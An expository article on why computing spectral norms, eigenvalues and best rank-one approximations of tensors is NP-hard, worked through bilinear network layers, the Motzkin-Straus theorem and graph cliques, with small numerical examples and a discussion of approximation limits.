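# NP-hardness of tensor spectral norms and tensor eigenvalues

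## Tensors, polynomial networks and what NP-hardness says

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of indices it has. A vector has order one, a matrix has order two, and a box of numbers a[i,j,k] has order three. The spectral norm of a tensor is the largest value it can produce when multiplied by vectors of length one. For a matrix, this is the largest singular value, which ordinary numerical software finds quickly even when the matrix has thousands of rows. For tensors of order three and above, computing the spectral norm is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked on every tensor would also give fast methods for many scheduling, routing and graph problems for which nobody has published one.

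The question comes up for neural networks whose only nonlinear operation is multiplying linear functions of the input, because every output is then a polynomial in the inputs. To guarantee that no input of a given length pushes an output past some limit, we need an upper bound on the polynomial's maximum over a ball. That maximum is a spectral norm or very close to one.

Two papers of 2005 started the subject. Lim, in *Singular Values and Eigenvalues of Tensors*, began with the fact that the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are the stationary values of a quadratic form on the unit sphere, and replaced the quadratic form with forms of higher degree. Qi (2005), in *Eigenvalues of a real supersymmetric tensor*, came to tensor eigenvalues from control engineering, where the stability of a system can depend on whether a form of even degree is positive at every nonzero input. Qi (2012), in *The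 Spectral Theory of Tensors (Rough Version)*, grants that the idea may have appeared earlier but dates the field's rapid growth from these two papers. Hillar and Lim (2013), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, then found that almost none of the standard computations of linear algebra stay feasible at order three. The problems they list as NP-hard include eigenvalues, singular values, rank and the spectral norm.

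### From a layer to a tensor

A matrix A can be read as a table, or as a function that takes two vectors u and v and returns the number uᵀAv, the sum of all the products a[i,j] uᵢ vⱼ. The function is linear in u and linear in v. An order-three tensor is the same thing with one more slot:

A(u, v, w) = the sum over i, j, k of a[i,j,k] uᵢ vⱼ wₖ.

A tensor's entries and its multilinear form carry the same information, since a[i,j,k] is the value of that function at the i-th, j-th and k-th basis vectors. A tensor is symmetric if reordering the indices never changes an entry. Putting one vector x into every slot of a tensor of order d gives a polynomial whose terms all have degree d, also called a form. Every form comes from a symmetric tensor in this way.

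A bilinear layer computes

f(x) = P[(Wx) * (Vx)],

where W, V and P are matrices of weights and * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Most network layers send each intermediate number through a fixed bent function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. Here the multiplication is the only nonlinear step. The layer is a simplified version of the gated linear unit, a component of many language models, in which one of the two factors first passes through such a function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the simplification costs little performance. Their interest in it was that the weights of a bilinear layer can be analysed exactly, without running any data through the network.

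The analysis starts from one hidden unit. Write w for the a-th row of W and v for the a-th row of V. Unit a computes (w·x)(v·x), which multiplies out to a sum of terms W[a,i] V[a,j] xᵢ xⱼ. The matrix P then mixes the hidden units, so output k is a sum of terms B[k,i,j] xᵢ xⱼ with

B[k,i,j] = the sum over a of P[k,a] W[a,i] V[a,j].

This B is the interaction tensor. It has order three, with one index for the output and two for the inputs, and its entry B[k,i,j] is the weight of the product xᵢxⱼ in output k. Fixing k gives a matrix, the slice for output k. Since xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the average of B[k,i,j] and B[k,j,i] affects the output, so we can replace both entries with that average, which makes every slice symmetric. The tensor as a whole is usually not symmetric, because outputs and inputs have different roles.

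A layer with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is small enough to do by hand. Let both rows of W be (1, 0), let V have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let P have the rows (½, ½) and (1, −1). The first hidden unit computes x₁(x₁ + x₂) and the second computes x₁(x₁ − x₂). Half their sum is x₁², and their difference is 2x₁x₂, so

f(x) = (x₁², 2x₁x₂).

The formula for B gives the same result in tensor form. For each hidden unit, the outer product of the matching rows of W and V is a matrix. The first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The slice for output 1 is half their sum, which has a single 1 in the top left corner. Their difference has a single 2 in the top right corner, and averaging it with its transpose gives the slice for output 2, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Three of the tensor's eight entries are 1 and the rest are zero.

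### The spectral norm and the longest output

The spectral norm of an order-three tensor A is the largest absolute value of A(u, v, w) over all unit vectors u, v and w. The definition is the same for higher orders, with more unit vectors. For a matrix A and a fixed v, the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀAv points along Av, and the maximum is the length of Av. The spectral norm of a matrix is therefore the greatest length to which it can stretch a unit vector, which is its largest singular value. Lim defined singular values of tensors so that the largest one equals the spectral norm at every order.

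The same trick, run backwards, turns the length of a layer's output into an order-three problem. The length of f(x) is the largest value of u·f(x) over unit vectors u, and u·f(x) is B(u, x, x). Hence the longest output over all unit inputs is

the maximum of B(u, x, x) over unit vectors u and x.

When B has symmetric slices, its spectral norm equals the maximum taken with the same vector in both input slots, even though the norm allows two different vectors. Fixing u leaves a symmetric matrix Q, and the largest |xᵀQy| over unit vectors occurs with y = x or y = −x, where x is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Hillar and Lim attribute this equality to He, Li and Zhang and derive it from Banach's theorem that a fully symmetric tensor attains its spectral norm with the same vector in every slot. The four-slot form in their derivation does not appear to be fully symmetric,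 since exchanging its second and third arguments can change its value, but the eigenvalue argument does not require full symmetry.

The small layer's longest output on the unit circle is easy to find. Let t = x₁², so that x₂² = 1 − t. The squared length of the output is t² + 4t(1 − t) = 4t − 3t², which has a maximum of 4/3 at t = 2/3. The norm is therefore 2/√3, about 1.155. Neither component of the output exceeds 1 on the circle, but the longest output comes from an input that makes both fairly large.

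Multiplying the input by R multiplies a form of degree d by R^d, so multiplying a bound on the unit ball by R^d gives a bound on the ball of radius R. For a bilinear layer the factor is R², even though the tensor has order three, because only two of its slots take the input and the third takes an output direction. At radius 3, the small layer's longest output has length 9 × 1.155, or about 10.4.

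With biases, a bilinear layer P[(Wx + b) * (Vx + c)] is no longer homogeneous, because it has terms of degree two, one and zero. The usual fix is to append a constant 1 to the input, giving x′ = (x, 1), and to append b to W and c to V as extra columns. The result is a bilinear layer in x′ with no biases. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) describe this step in *Weight-based Decomposition*, and Hillar and Lim similarly use an extra unknown z to raise the lower-degree terms in systems of quadratic equations to degree two. If x has length at most R, then x′ has length at most √(R² + 1), so the output has length at most R² + 1 times the norm of the enlarged tensor.

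That bound is valid but can be well above the function's largest absolute value, because the norm ranges over all unit vectors in the enlarged space, and most of them don't correspond to any actual input with a last coordinate of 1. For example, the function (x + 1)(x − 1) = x² − 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 has a largest absolute value of 1, at x = 0. The enlarged form x² − z² also has a largest absolute value of 1 on the unit circle, but multiplying by R² + 1 = 2 gives a bound of 2. Appending a constant other than 1 and dividing the biases by it sometimes gives a smaller bound, but no constant gives a bound below 2 in this example.

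### One output direction, and all of them

If somebody fixes the output direction u in advance, everything is easy. The quantity u·f(x) is a single quadratic form xᵀQ_u x, whose matrix Q_u is the sum of the slices weighted by the entries of u. In a classifier, u might have a 1 for one class, a −1 for another and zeros elsewhere, and then u·f(x) is the margin by which the first class beats the second. Q_u is symmetric, so it has perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ with real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, and

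u·f(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + … + λₙ(vₙ·x)².

For a unit vector x, the squares add up to 1, so the output in direction u is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues and reaches each at the corresponding eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues use this decomposition to identify which input patterns drive a given output. The decomposition also gives the exact minimum and maximum of that output over unit vectors in roughly n³ arithmetic operations.

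In the small layer, Q_u has rows (u₁, u₂) and (u₂, 0), and its largest eigenvalue is (u₁ + √(u₁² + 4u₂²))/2. This equals 1 at u = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). Between those points it rises to a maximum of 2/√3 at u = (1/√3, √(2/3)), which agrees with the direct calculation.

So the length of the longest output is the largest eigenvalue of Q_u, maximised over u. This eigenvalue is quick to compute for any one u. With two outputs, u lies on a circle, and checking a fine grid of directions is enough. With m outputs, u lies on a sphere in m dimensions, and the number of points in a comparably fine grid grows exponentially with m. The largest eigenvalue is convex in u, because it is a maximum over x of the functions u·f(x), each linear in u. Convexity makes a function easier to minimise, but it doesn't help much with maximising one over a ball, where the function can have many separate peaks.

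A single output of degree three has the same problem, even without u. On the unit circle, the cubic x₁³ + 0.9x₂³ has a peak of height 1 at (1, 0) and another of height 0.9 at (0, 1), so a method that only moves uphill may stop at the lower one. For a quadratic form xᵀQx, every local maximum on the sphere is global. Lower peaks alone don't make a problem hard. For example, a sum of a hundred cubes with positive coefficients has a hundred peaks, but the highest is easy to find because it belongs to the largest coefficient. Showing that the general problem is hard takes a different kind of argument.

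### What NP-hardness rules out

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the input, here the number of bits needed to write the tensor's entries as fractions. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of that size. Computer scientists also prefer yes-or-no questions. These suit norms, which can be irrational even when the tensor's entries are whole numbers. The small layer's norm, for example, is 2/√3, but a machine can answer exactly whether it is at most 1.2.

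P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time. A Sudoku is the example Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, give: filling in the grid may take a long while, and checking a full grid takes seconds. (The formal version needs Sudokus of every size, not only nine by nine.)

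A reduction from one problem to another is a method for solving the first using a solver for the second. Suppose a polynomial-time method turned any Sudoku into a tensor whose norm was above some threshold if the puzzle had a solution and below it if not. Then a fast program for computing norms could be used to quickly decide whether a Sudoku has a solution. A reduction from norms to Sudoku would show only that norms are no harder than Sudoku, which is true of many easy problems too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it is enough to reduce one NP-complete problem to it, because every problem in NP reduces to each NP-complete problem. Hillar and Lim start from questions about graphs, such as whether the vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match.

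All of this assumes that P ≠ NP. That question has been open since 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*) and remained so at the end of November 2026, though most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns computations built only from additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Proving it does not settle P versus NP. Even if P did equal NP, the resulting algorithm for norms might still be far too slow to use.

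Unless P = NP, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. NP-hardness doesn't determine how much slower than polynomial the best algorithm must be, so it doesn't mean "needs exponential time", as readers often assume. There is now even less reason to equate the two, because OpenAI proved the exponential-time hypothesis false in October 2026, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported. That hypothesis was the widespread assumption that satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

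NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. It applies to the family of all tensors, not to any individual tensor, and some are easy, like the small layer above, which took three lines to work out. An algorithm might be fast and correct on nearly every tensor that arises in practice without contradicting the theorem, as long as it is slow or wrong on some tensors. The theorem leaves open whether the tensor of a trained network is a difficult one.

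An approximate norm may be enough. The strongest kind of approximation algorithm is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS, which returns a value within relative error ε for any tensor and any ε, in time polynomial in both the input size N and 1/ε. A running time of N²/ε³ would qualify, but N^(1/ε) would not, although it is polynomial for each fixed ε, because an error of one per cent would take N¹⁰⁰ steps. Hillar and Lim prove that the spectral norm has no FPTAS unless P = NP. That result does not settle whether cruder approximations are possible, and some NP-hard problems have good ones. For example, Goemans and Williamson found a polynomial-time method for splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which always gets at least 0.878 of the maximum number.

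### Finding a large output and ruling out a larger one

Running the layer on any input and measuring the output gives a lower bound on the norm. The natural way to search for a good input alternates between two easy steps. The first fixes u and takes the top eigenvector of Q_u as the new x, and the second fixes x and points u along f(x). The value never decreases. In the small layer, starting from the second output, u = (0, 1), the values are 1, 1.118, 1.146 and so on towards 1.155. Starting from the first output, u = (1, 0), the top eigenvector is (1, 0), its output is (1, 0) again, and the search stays at 1. A slight perturbation is enough to escape this point, but it would not be enough at a local maximum below the global one.

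Even the successful run shows only that the norm is at least about 1.155. A safety guarantee needs the opposite inequality, and for that one wants a certificate, meaning a proof, which a machine can check quickly, that no unit input does better than some number. The small layer has a perfect one. For every x,

(4/3)(x₁² + x₂²)² − |f(x)|² = (1/3)(x₁² − 2x₂²)².

The right-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so |f(x)|² is at most 4/3 on the unit circle. Anyone can verify the identity by multiplying it out, without knowing how it was found.

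Flattening the tensor into a matrix, called an unfolding, gives a certificate that takes less computation. With the outputs as rows and the four input pairs as columns, the small layer's tensor becomes the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Its largest singular value, √2 or about 1.414, is an upper bound on the tensor's norm because, for any unit vector x, the four products xᵢxⱼ also form a unit vector. The bound is 22 per cent too high because the matrix norm is a maximum over all unit vectors with four entries, including many that no x can produce.

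For a single quadratic form, the eigenvalue decomposition both finds the maximum and proves that no larger value exists. The top eigenvector of Q_u attains the maximum λ, and the decomposition writes λ|x|² − xᵀQ_u x as a sum of squares with nonnegative coefficients, which certifies the upper bound. For tensors of order three or higher, a short certificate probably doesn't always exist. A reduction of the kind described above maps solvable puzzles to tensors of large norm and unsolvable puzzles to tensors of small norm. If every true upper bound on a norm had a short proof, then every unsolvable puzzle would have a short proof that it is unsolvable, which few complexity theorists expect. A thousand searches that all stop at the same value may well have found the norm, but they don't prove that no larger value exists.

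## A bilinear layer built from a graph: the largest output and the clique problem

A graph is a set of n vertices and a set of edges, each of which joins two vertices. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge, and the clique number ω is the size of the largest clique. In 1972 Karp proved that deciding whether a graph has a clique of at least k vertices is NP-complete. Checking a proposed clique is quick, because it only requires looking up k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but the number of candidates can be enormous.

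Any graph gives a bilinear layer with one input per vertex and one hidden unit per edge. For the edge {i, j}, the row of W picks out xᵢ, the row of V picks out √2 xⱼ, and P passes the product on unchanged to an output of its own. That output is √2 xᵢxⱼ, so the squared length of the whole output is

|f(x)|² = 2 × the sum of xᵢ²xⱼ² over all edges {i, j}.

Over all inputs of length at most 1, the longest output has length √(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the graph's clique number. A fast program for computing this maximum for any bilinear layer could therefore also compute clique numbers quickly.

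### The Motzkin-Straus theorem

Only the squares of the inputs appear in the formula, so let pᵢ = xᵢ². When x is a unit vector, the pᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, and every such list of weights comes from some unit vector. (Shorter inputs only give shorter outputs.) The question is now how to spread one unit of weight over the vertices so as to maximise

F(p) = 2 × the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all edges {i, j}.

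Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that the maximum is 1 − 1/ω.

One half of the proof is a calculation with weight 1/ω on each vertex of a largest clique. The clique has ω(ω − 1)/2 edges, and each contributes 2/ω², for a total of (ω − 1)/ω.

For the other half, we need to show that no other way of spreading the weight does better. Guo (2016), in *Lecture 4*, does this by moving weight between vertices that are not neighbours. Suppose vertices i and j both carry weight and no edge joins them. Let Sᵢ be the total weight on the neighbours of i, and Sⱼ the same for j. Because i and j are not neighbours, moving an amount t from j to i leaves both sums unchanged, so F changes by 2t(Sᵢ − Sⱼ). If Sᵢ is at least Sⱼ, we can move all of j's weight to i without lowering F, and otherwise we can move all of i's weight to j. Either way, one fewer vertex carries weight.

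After at most n − 1 such moves, the vertices that still carry weight form a clique, say of k vertices. Every pair of vertices in a clique is joined by an edge, so F = (Σpᵢ)² − Σpᵢ² = 1 − Σpᵢ². The k weights add up to 1, so Σpᵢ² is at least 1/k by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. F is therefore now at most 1 − 1/k, which is at most 1 − 1/ω. No move lowered F, so the same bound holds for the original weights.

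For example, in the 5-cycle, which is five vertices in a ring, putting weight 1/5 on every vertex gives F = 0.4. Vertices 1 and 3 are not neighbours, and moving the weight of 3 to 1 leaves F at 0.4. Moving the weight of 4 to 2 raises F to 0.48, and moving the weight of 5 to 2 leaves it there. Vertices 1 and 2 now have weights 2/5 and 3/5. They are neighbours, so they form a clique, and giving each weight 1/2 raises F to 0.5.

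If a unit input gives a squared output length above 1 − 1/k, applying these moves to it produces a clique of more than k vertices. A method that reliably found inputs with near-maximal output length could therefore be used to find the cliques themselves, as well as their size.

*A tensor's spectral bound on the clique number* (2024) extends this result to products of more than two inputs, using the same kind of argument. For t at most ω, if the weights in each clique of t vertices are multiplied together and the products are added, the largest possible sum is C(ω, t)/ωᵗ, where C(ω, t) is the number of ways to choose t of ω vertices. For example, a layer can have one output xᵢxⱼxₖ for every triangle in a graph. Its squared output length is a sum of products of three weights, so its largest output length is √(C(ω, 3)/ω³), which also determines the clique number of any graph that has a triangle.

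### Two small graphs

The largest clique in the 5-cycle is a single edge, so ω = 2 and the longest output has length √(1/2), or about 0.707. The input (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 attains this length, with one output coordinate equal to about 0.707 and the other four equal to zero.

Adding a chord between vertices 1 and 3 makes vertices 1, 2 and 3 a triangle, so ω = 3 and the maximum output length grows to √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. The input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)/√3 attains this maximum, with three nonzero output entries of 0.471 each. Spreading the input evenly over all five vertices gives an output of length 0.632 without the chord and 0.693 with it.

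A search that improves an input step by step can stop before it finds the longest output. Suppose a graph has two separate pieces, a triangle and a clique of four vertices. The longest output has length √(3/4), or about 0.866, and comes from the four-vertex clique. An input spread evenly over the triangle gives an output of length √(2/3), or about 0.816. Shifting a small share ε of the weight to the four-vertex clique changes the squared length to at most (2/3)(1 − ε)² + (3/4)ε², which is below 2/3 when ε is small. The search that alternates between output directions and inputs returns to the triangle from any nearby starting point.

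The largest clique is easy to see in a graph with five or seven vertices, but finding it may be infeasible in one with thousands. Each hidden unit in the layer is still very easy to interpret, because it multiplies two known inputs and writes the result to its own output. The eigenvalue decomposition of one output gives two nonzero eigenvalues, 0.707 and −0.707. In the first eigenvector the two inputs are equal, and in the second they are opposite. The list of edges describes the layer completely. The longest output is hard to find because the products share a limited input length, and how many of them can be large together depends on how the edges overlap. Understanding every unit exactly therefore does not by itself give a good bound on their combined output.

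### The unfolding gives the same bound for both graphs

The easily computed upper bound from flattening the tensor does not depend on the overlaps. The flattened matrix has a row for each output and a column for each ordered pair of inputs. With symmetric slices, the row for edge {i, j} has 1/√2 in columns (i, j) and (j, i) and zeros elsewhere. Each row is a unit vector, and no two rows have a nonzero entry in the same column, so the rows are orthonormal and every singular value is 1. The upper bound is therefore 1 for any graph with at least one edge. It is 41 per cent too high for the 5-cycle and 22 per cent too high for the 5-cycle with the chord added.

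To see where the excess comes from, expand (x₁² + … + xₙ²)² = 1. For a unit vector x,

|f(x)|² = 1 − the sum of all xᵢ⁴ − 2 × the sum of xᵢ²xⱼ² over pairs that are not edges.

The unfolding allows all the weight to be on x₁x₂ and none on x₁² or x₂², which no real input can achieve. For an input supported on a clique of ω vertices, the squares take up at least 1/ω of the total weight.

Flattening the tensor another way does not improve the bound. If the rows correspond to one of the two input slots, they are again perpendicular, but the row for vertex i has length √(dᵢ/2), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of i. The bound is the largest of these lengths, which is 1 for the 5-cycle and √(3/2), about 1.22, for the graph with the chord. In *Nuclear Norm of Higher-Order Tensors*, Friedland and Lim (2014) take the smallest of the bounds from the three flattenings of an order-three tensor, which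 is still 1 for both graphs.

Pearce and colleagues suggest using the singular vectors of the output-by-input-pairs matrix to find a layer's most important directions when no meaningful features are known in advance. In a graph layer all the singular values are equal, so this procedure cannot rank the directions by importance.

### One input does as well as two

The spectral norm allows two different unit vectors, u and v, as inputs. The eigenvector argument already shows that allowing them to differ does not increase the maximum, but we can also prove this directly by merging the two vectors into one.

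Write B(u, v) for the list of outputs when u goes into one slot and v into the other, so that B(x, x) = f(x). Let p and q be the unit vectors along u + v and u − v, and let s = (1 + u·v)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. Since |u + v|² = 4s and |u − v|² = 4(1 − s), multiplying out gives

(uvᵀ + vuᵀ)/2 = s ppᵀ − (1 − s) qqᵀ.

(If u = v or u = −v, one of the two terms has coefficient zero and its vector doesn't matter.) Because the slices are symmetric, the outputs depend on u and v only through the matrix on the left, and they depend on it linearly. Hence

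B(u, v) = s f(p) − (1 − s) f(q).

The length of a vector is a convex function and doesn't change when the vector changes sign. So the length of B(u, v) is at most s|f(p)| + (1 − s)|f(q)|, a weighted average of the lengths of two of the layer's outputs. At least one of the single inputs p and q therefore gives an output at least as long as B(u, v).

For a single edge with u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the pair gives √2/2, or about 0.707. Here p = (1, 1)/√2 gives 0.707 and q = (1, −1)/√2 gives −0.707, so each matches the pair in absolute value.

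Hillar and Lim take this identity from He, Li and Zhang (2010), in *Approximation algorithms for homogeneous polynomial optimization with quadratic constraints*. Their own derivation applies Banach's theorem to the four-slot form

(uᵀA₁v)(wᵀA₁x) + … + (uᵀAₘv)(wᵀAₘx),

where A₁, …, Aₘ are the slices. The single edge confirms that this form need not be fully symmetric: putting e₁, e₂, e₁, e₂ into the four places gives 1/2, and swapping the middle two gives e₁, e₁, e₂, e₂ and the value 0. The identity itself is correct, as the argument above shows, so the theorems that rest on it stand.

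In a later paper, Friedland and Lim note that Banach's theorem does not apply to the order-four tensor they build from a graph, so they use two other properties of the tensor. Grouping its indices in pairs gives a positive semidefinite matrix, so they can use the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to reduce the four vectors to two. Its entries are also nonnegative, so they can replace the remaining vectors x and y with the single vector with entries √((xᵢ² + yᵢ²)/2). The norm is 1 − 1/ω, the square of the layer's norm. Computing the norm therefore remains NP-hard for order-four tensors that are nonnegative and positive semidefinite in this sense, although these two properties often make matrix problems easier.

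### Moving the threshold to 1

The layer has two small defects for a proof about computers that take rational numbers as input. Its weights include √2, and the threshold √(1 − 1/k) is usually irrational and changes with k. Hillar and Lim's version of the reduction removes both defects.

They replace the output √2 xᵢxⱼ by two identical outputs xᵢxⱼ, which contribute the same squared length. Then they pick a guess l for the clique number and add l further outputs, each equal to |x|²/l. On a unit vector, each of these is 1/l, and together they add l × 1/l² = 1/l to the squared length. (One output of |x|²/√l would have the same effect but would bring back an irrational weight.) The squared norm of the enlarged tensor is

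1 − 1/ω + 1/l = 1 + (ω − l)/(lω).

This is above 1 when the guess l is too low, exactly 1 when l = ω, and below 1 when l is too high. The norms for the two small graphs are as follows.

| Guess l | 5-cycle (ω = 2) | 5-cycle with a chord (ω = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.225 | 1.291 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.080 |
| 3 | 0.913 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.931 |

A fast algorithm for deciding whether a tensor's spectral norm is exactly 1 could find the graph's clique number by testing l = 1, 2, …, n. Multiplying every entry by a positive rational σ changes the threshold from 1 to σ. This gives Hillar and Lim's Theorem 1.10, that for any fixed nonzero rational σ, deciding whether σ is the spectral norm of an order-three tensor is NP-hard.

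In *Hardness and Approximation Results for L_p-Ball Constrained Homogeneous Polynomial Optimization Problems*, Hou and So (2017) credit He, Li and Zhang with the hardness result at order three and extend it to every higher order by adding slots of length one to the tensor, which leaves the norm unchanged. Computing the norm is also NP-hard for symmetric tensors, which correspond to a single polynomial output, but the proof needs a different construction.

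Theorem 1.11 does the same for approximations. Suppose a fast algorithm returns a lower bound on the norm that is at least 1 − ε times the true value. When l = ω the norm is 1, so the algorithm returns at most 1. When l is smaller than ω, the squared norm is at least 1 + 1/(ω(ω − 1)), with the smallest excess at l = ω − 1. If ε is small enough, the returned value is then still above 1, and the first l for which the algorithm returns 1 or less is the clique number. Hillar and Lim show that

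ε = 1 − (1 + 1/(N(N − 1)))^(−1/2), or about 1/(2N²),

is small enough, where N is the input size of the tensor. Approximating the norm to that accuracy is therefore NP-hard.

### What the reduction leaves open

Theorem 1.11 only concerns errors below 1/(2N²). For a graph with a thousand vertices, N is at least 1,000, so this is at most one part in two million. The error has to be this small because the norm changes very little when the clique number changes. Going from ω to ω + 1 raises the longest output by about 1/(2ω²). It rises from 0.707 to 0.816 at ω = 2, from 0.9487 to 0.9535 at ω = 10, and by only 0.00005 at ω = 100. *The Mathematics of Entanglement* (2016) finds a similar scale in a related problem from quantum theory, where distinguishing a clique of n vertices from one of n − 1 requires an accuracy of about 1/n².

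That rules out an FPTAS, which could reach the required accuracy in polynomial time because 1/ε is only about 2N². But the argument does not rule out an algorithm that gets within one per cent, or one that takes time N^(1/ε).

For the graph layers themselves, rough approximation is trivial. If the graph has an edge, the norm is between 0.707 and 1, so answering 0.841 for every such graph is correct to within a factor of 1.19. A better method is to choose a whole number m and check every set of at most m vertices for cliques. If the largest clique has fewer than m vertices, this finds it and gives the exact norm. If there is a clique of m vertices, the squared norm is between 1 − 1/m and 1, and reporting 1 − 1/m is off by at most a fraction 1/m. The number of sets is roughly nᵐ, which is polynomial for each fixed m, but an error of one per cent in the norm requires m = 50, and checking roughly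 n⁵⁰ sets is impractical.

The same kind of scheme works for any quadratic function of weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. De Klerk (2006), in *The complexity of optimizing over a simplex, hypercube or sphere*, describes a method by Bomze and de Klerk that tries all weights that are multiples of 1/m and takes the best, with an error of at most 1/m of the function's range. De Klerk notes that a similar result for higher degrees covers every form of fixed degree on the sphere in which all the exponents are even. This includes the squared output of a graph layer, but the scheme doesn't carry over to a typical bilinear layer, because its squared output includes terms with odd exponents, like x₁x₂x₃².

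Hillar and Lim quote a theorem of Håstad and Zuckerman that limits the accuracy of fast algorithms on graph layers much more sharply than 1/(2N²). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the size of a graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them, to within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. Swapping edges and non-edges turns independent sets into cliques, so the same holds for cliques. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm gave the squared norm of every graph layer to within n^(−c), for some fixed c between 0 and 1. It would also give 1/ω to within n^(−c), and therefore ω to within a factor of 1 + 2n^(1−c), which for large n is better than the theorem allows. So on these layers any fixed percentage error is achievable in polynomial time, at least in theory, but an error that shrinks as slowly as n^(−0.01) is not achievable unless P = NP. *Approximating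 the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2018) draws the corresponding conclusion for quadratic functions of weights, that a scheme that is polynomial for each fixed error is the best one can hope for.

Friedland and Lim show that approximating the norm to within any fixed absolute error δ is NP-hard, with no limit on the size of the entries. Multiplying the whole tensor by a large enough number makes the gap between the norms for neighbouring clique numbers exceed δ, so the result doesn't rule out a fast algorithm with a fixed relative error. Graph layers can't settle the separate problem of how small a relative error a fast algorithm can guarantee on arbitrary tensors.

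### The strongest component of a tensor

A tensor has rank one if its entries are products uᵢvⱼwₖ of the entries of three vectors. Many methods in data analysis try to write a tensor as a sum of a few rank-one tensors, and the obvious first step is to find the rank-one tensor closest to the original. Finding it is exactly as hard as computing the spectral norm.

To see why, measure the distance between tensors by the sum of squared differences of their entries, and write the piece as σ times the product of unit vectors u, v and w. Let ‖A‖² be the sum of the squared entries of A. The squared distance is

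‖A‖² − 2σA(u, v, w) + σ².

For fixed vectors, the squared error is smallest at σ = A(u, v, w), where it equals ‖A‖² − A(u, v, w)². The best rank-one approximation therefore uses the vectors that maximise |A(u, v, w)|, and its σ is the spectral norm, up to sign. Since finding this approximation also gives the norm, Hillar and Lim conclude in Theorem 1.13 that the approximation problem is NP-hard. They add that the standard tensor data models PARAFAC, CANDECOMP and TUCKER are therefore NP-hard to fit even in the simplest case.

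In a graph layer each edge contributes 1 to ‖A‖², so the squared distance from A to its best rank-one approximation is the number of edges minus (1 − 1/ω). This is 4.5 for the 5-cycle and about 5.33 for the graph with the chord. A largest clique gives a best rank-one approximation. In the second graph that clique is the triangle, and the approximation combines the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0)/√3 with equal weights on the triangle's three outputs.

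This matters for methods that decompose a tensor by subtracting its strongest component, then the strongest component of what remains, and so on. For a matrix, this procedure gives the singular value decomposition. Each step is fast and lowers the rank by one, and after r steps the subtracted components add up to the best rank-r approximation. For a tensor, even the first step is NP-hard in general. In practice people use a local search, and the example of the triangle and the four-vertex clique shows how it can return the second-strongest component instead of the strongest.

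Even if every step is exact, peeling does not give for tensors what it gives for matrices. In *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, Stegeman and Comon (2009) studied 2 × 2 × 2 tensors, where a randomly chosen tensor has rank 2 or 3. They proved that subtracting the best rank-one piece from a typical tensor of rank 2 raises the rank to 3. For a typical tensor of rank 3, the rank stays at 3.

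Peeling can still produce a usable approximation, since every step reduces the distance. *Low-rank methods for high-dimensional approximation and model order reduction* (2015) reports that such greedy schemes can converge much more slowly than the best approximation with the same number of pieces. A common remedy is to readjust the earlier pieces after each new one. Stegeman and Comon also note that plain peeling does work for tensors that can be made diagonal by rotating each index, so that entries are nonzero only where all three indices are equal.

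## A single cubic or quartic output: independent sets, signs and real equations

A bilinear layer has outputs of degree two, and the difficulty lies in how long they can be jointly. In other parts of a network a single output is enough to cause the same difficulty. One example is an attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text. For positions s and t, which hold the vectors x_s and x_t, the layer computes a score (W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_s). It then adds up the vectors W_V x_s, each multiplied by its score. Standard models first pass the scores through softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights with sum 1. Without softmax, the output at position t is

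the sum over s of ((W_Q x_t)·(W_K x_s)) W_V x_s.

Each term multiplies three linear functions of the input, so every coordinate of the output is a cubic form in the vector that lists all the positions. Two stacked bilinear layers without biases give quartic forms, because the second layer multiplies quadratic forms together.

The eigenvalue decomposition directly gives the maximum of a single quadratic output, but finding the maximum of a single cubic output is NP-hard, even if every coefficient is 0 or 1.

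### Banach's theorem

Different tensors can give the same polynomial. The cubic x₁x₂x₃ comes from the tensor whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in position (1, 2, 3), and also from the symmetric tensor with 1/6 in each of the six positions that permute 1, 2 and 3. The first tensor has spectral norm 1, since each of its three slots can take a different basis vector. But the polynomial never exceeds 1/(3√3), about 0.192, on the unit sphere.

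Banach proved in 1938 that a symmetric tensor of any order attains its spectral norm with the same unit vector in every slot. For a polynomial of one input, the spectral norm of its symmetric tensor is therefore the largest absolute value of the output over unit inputs.

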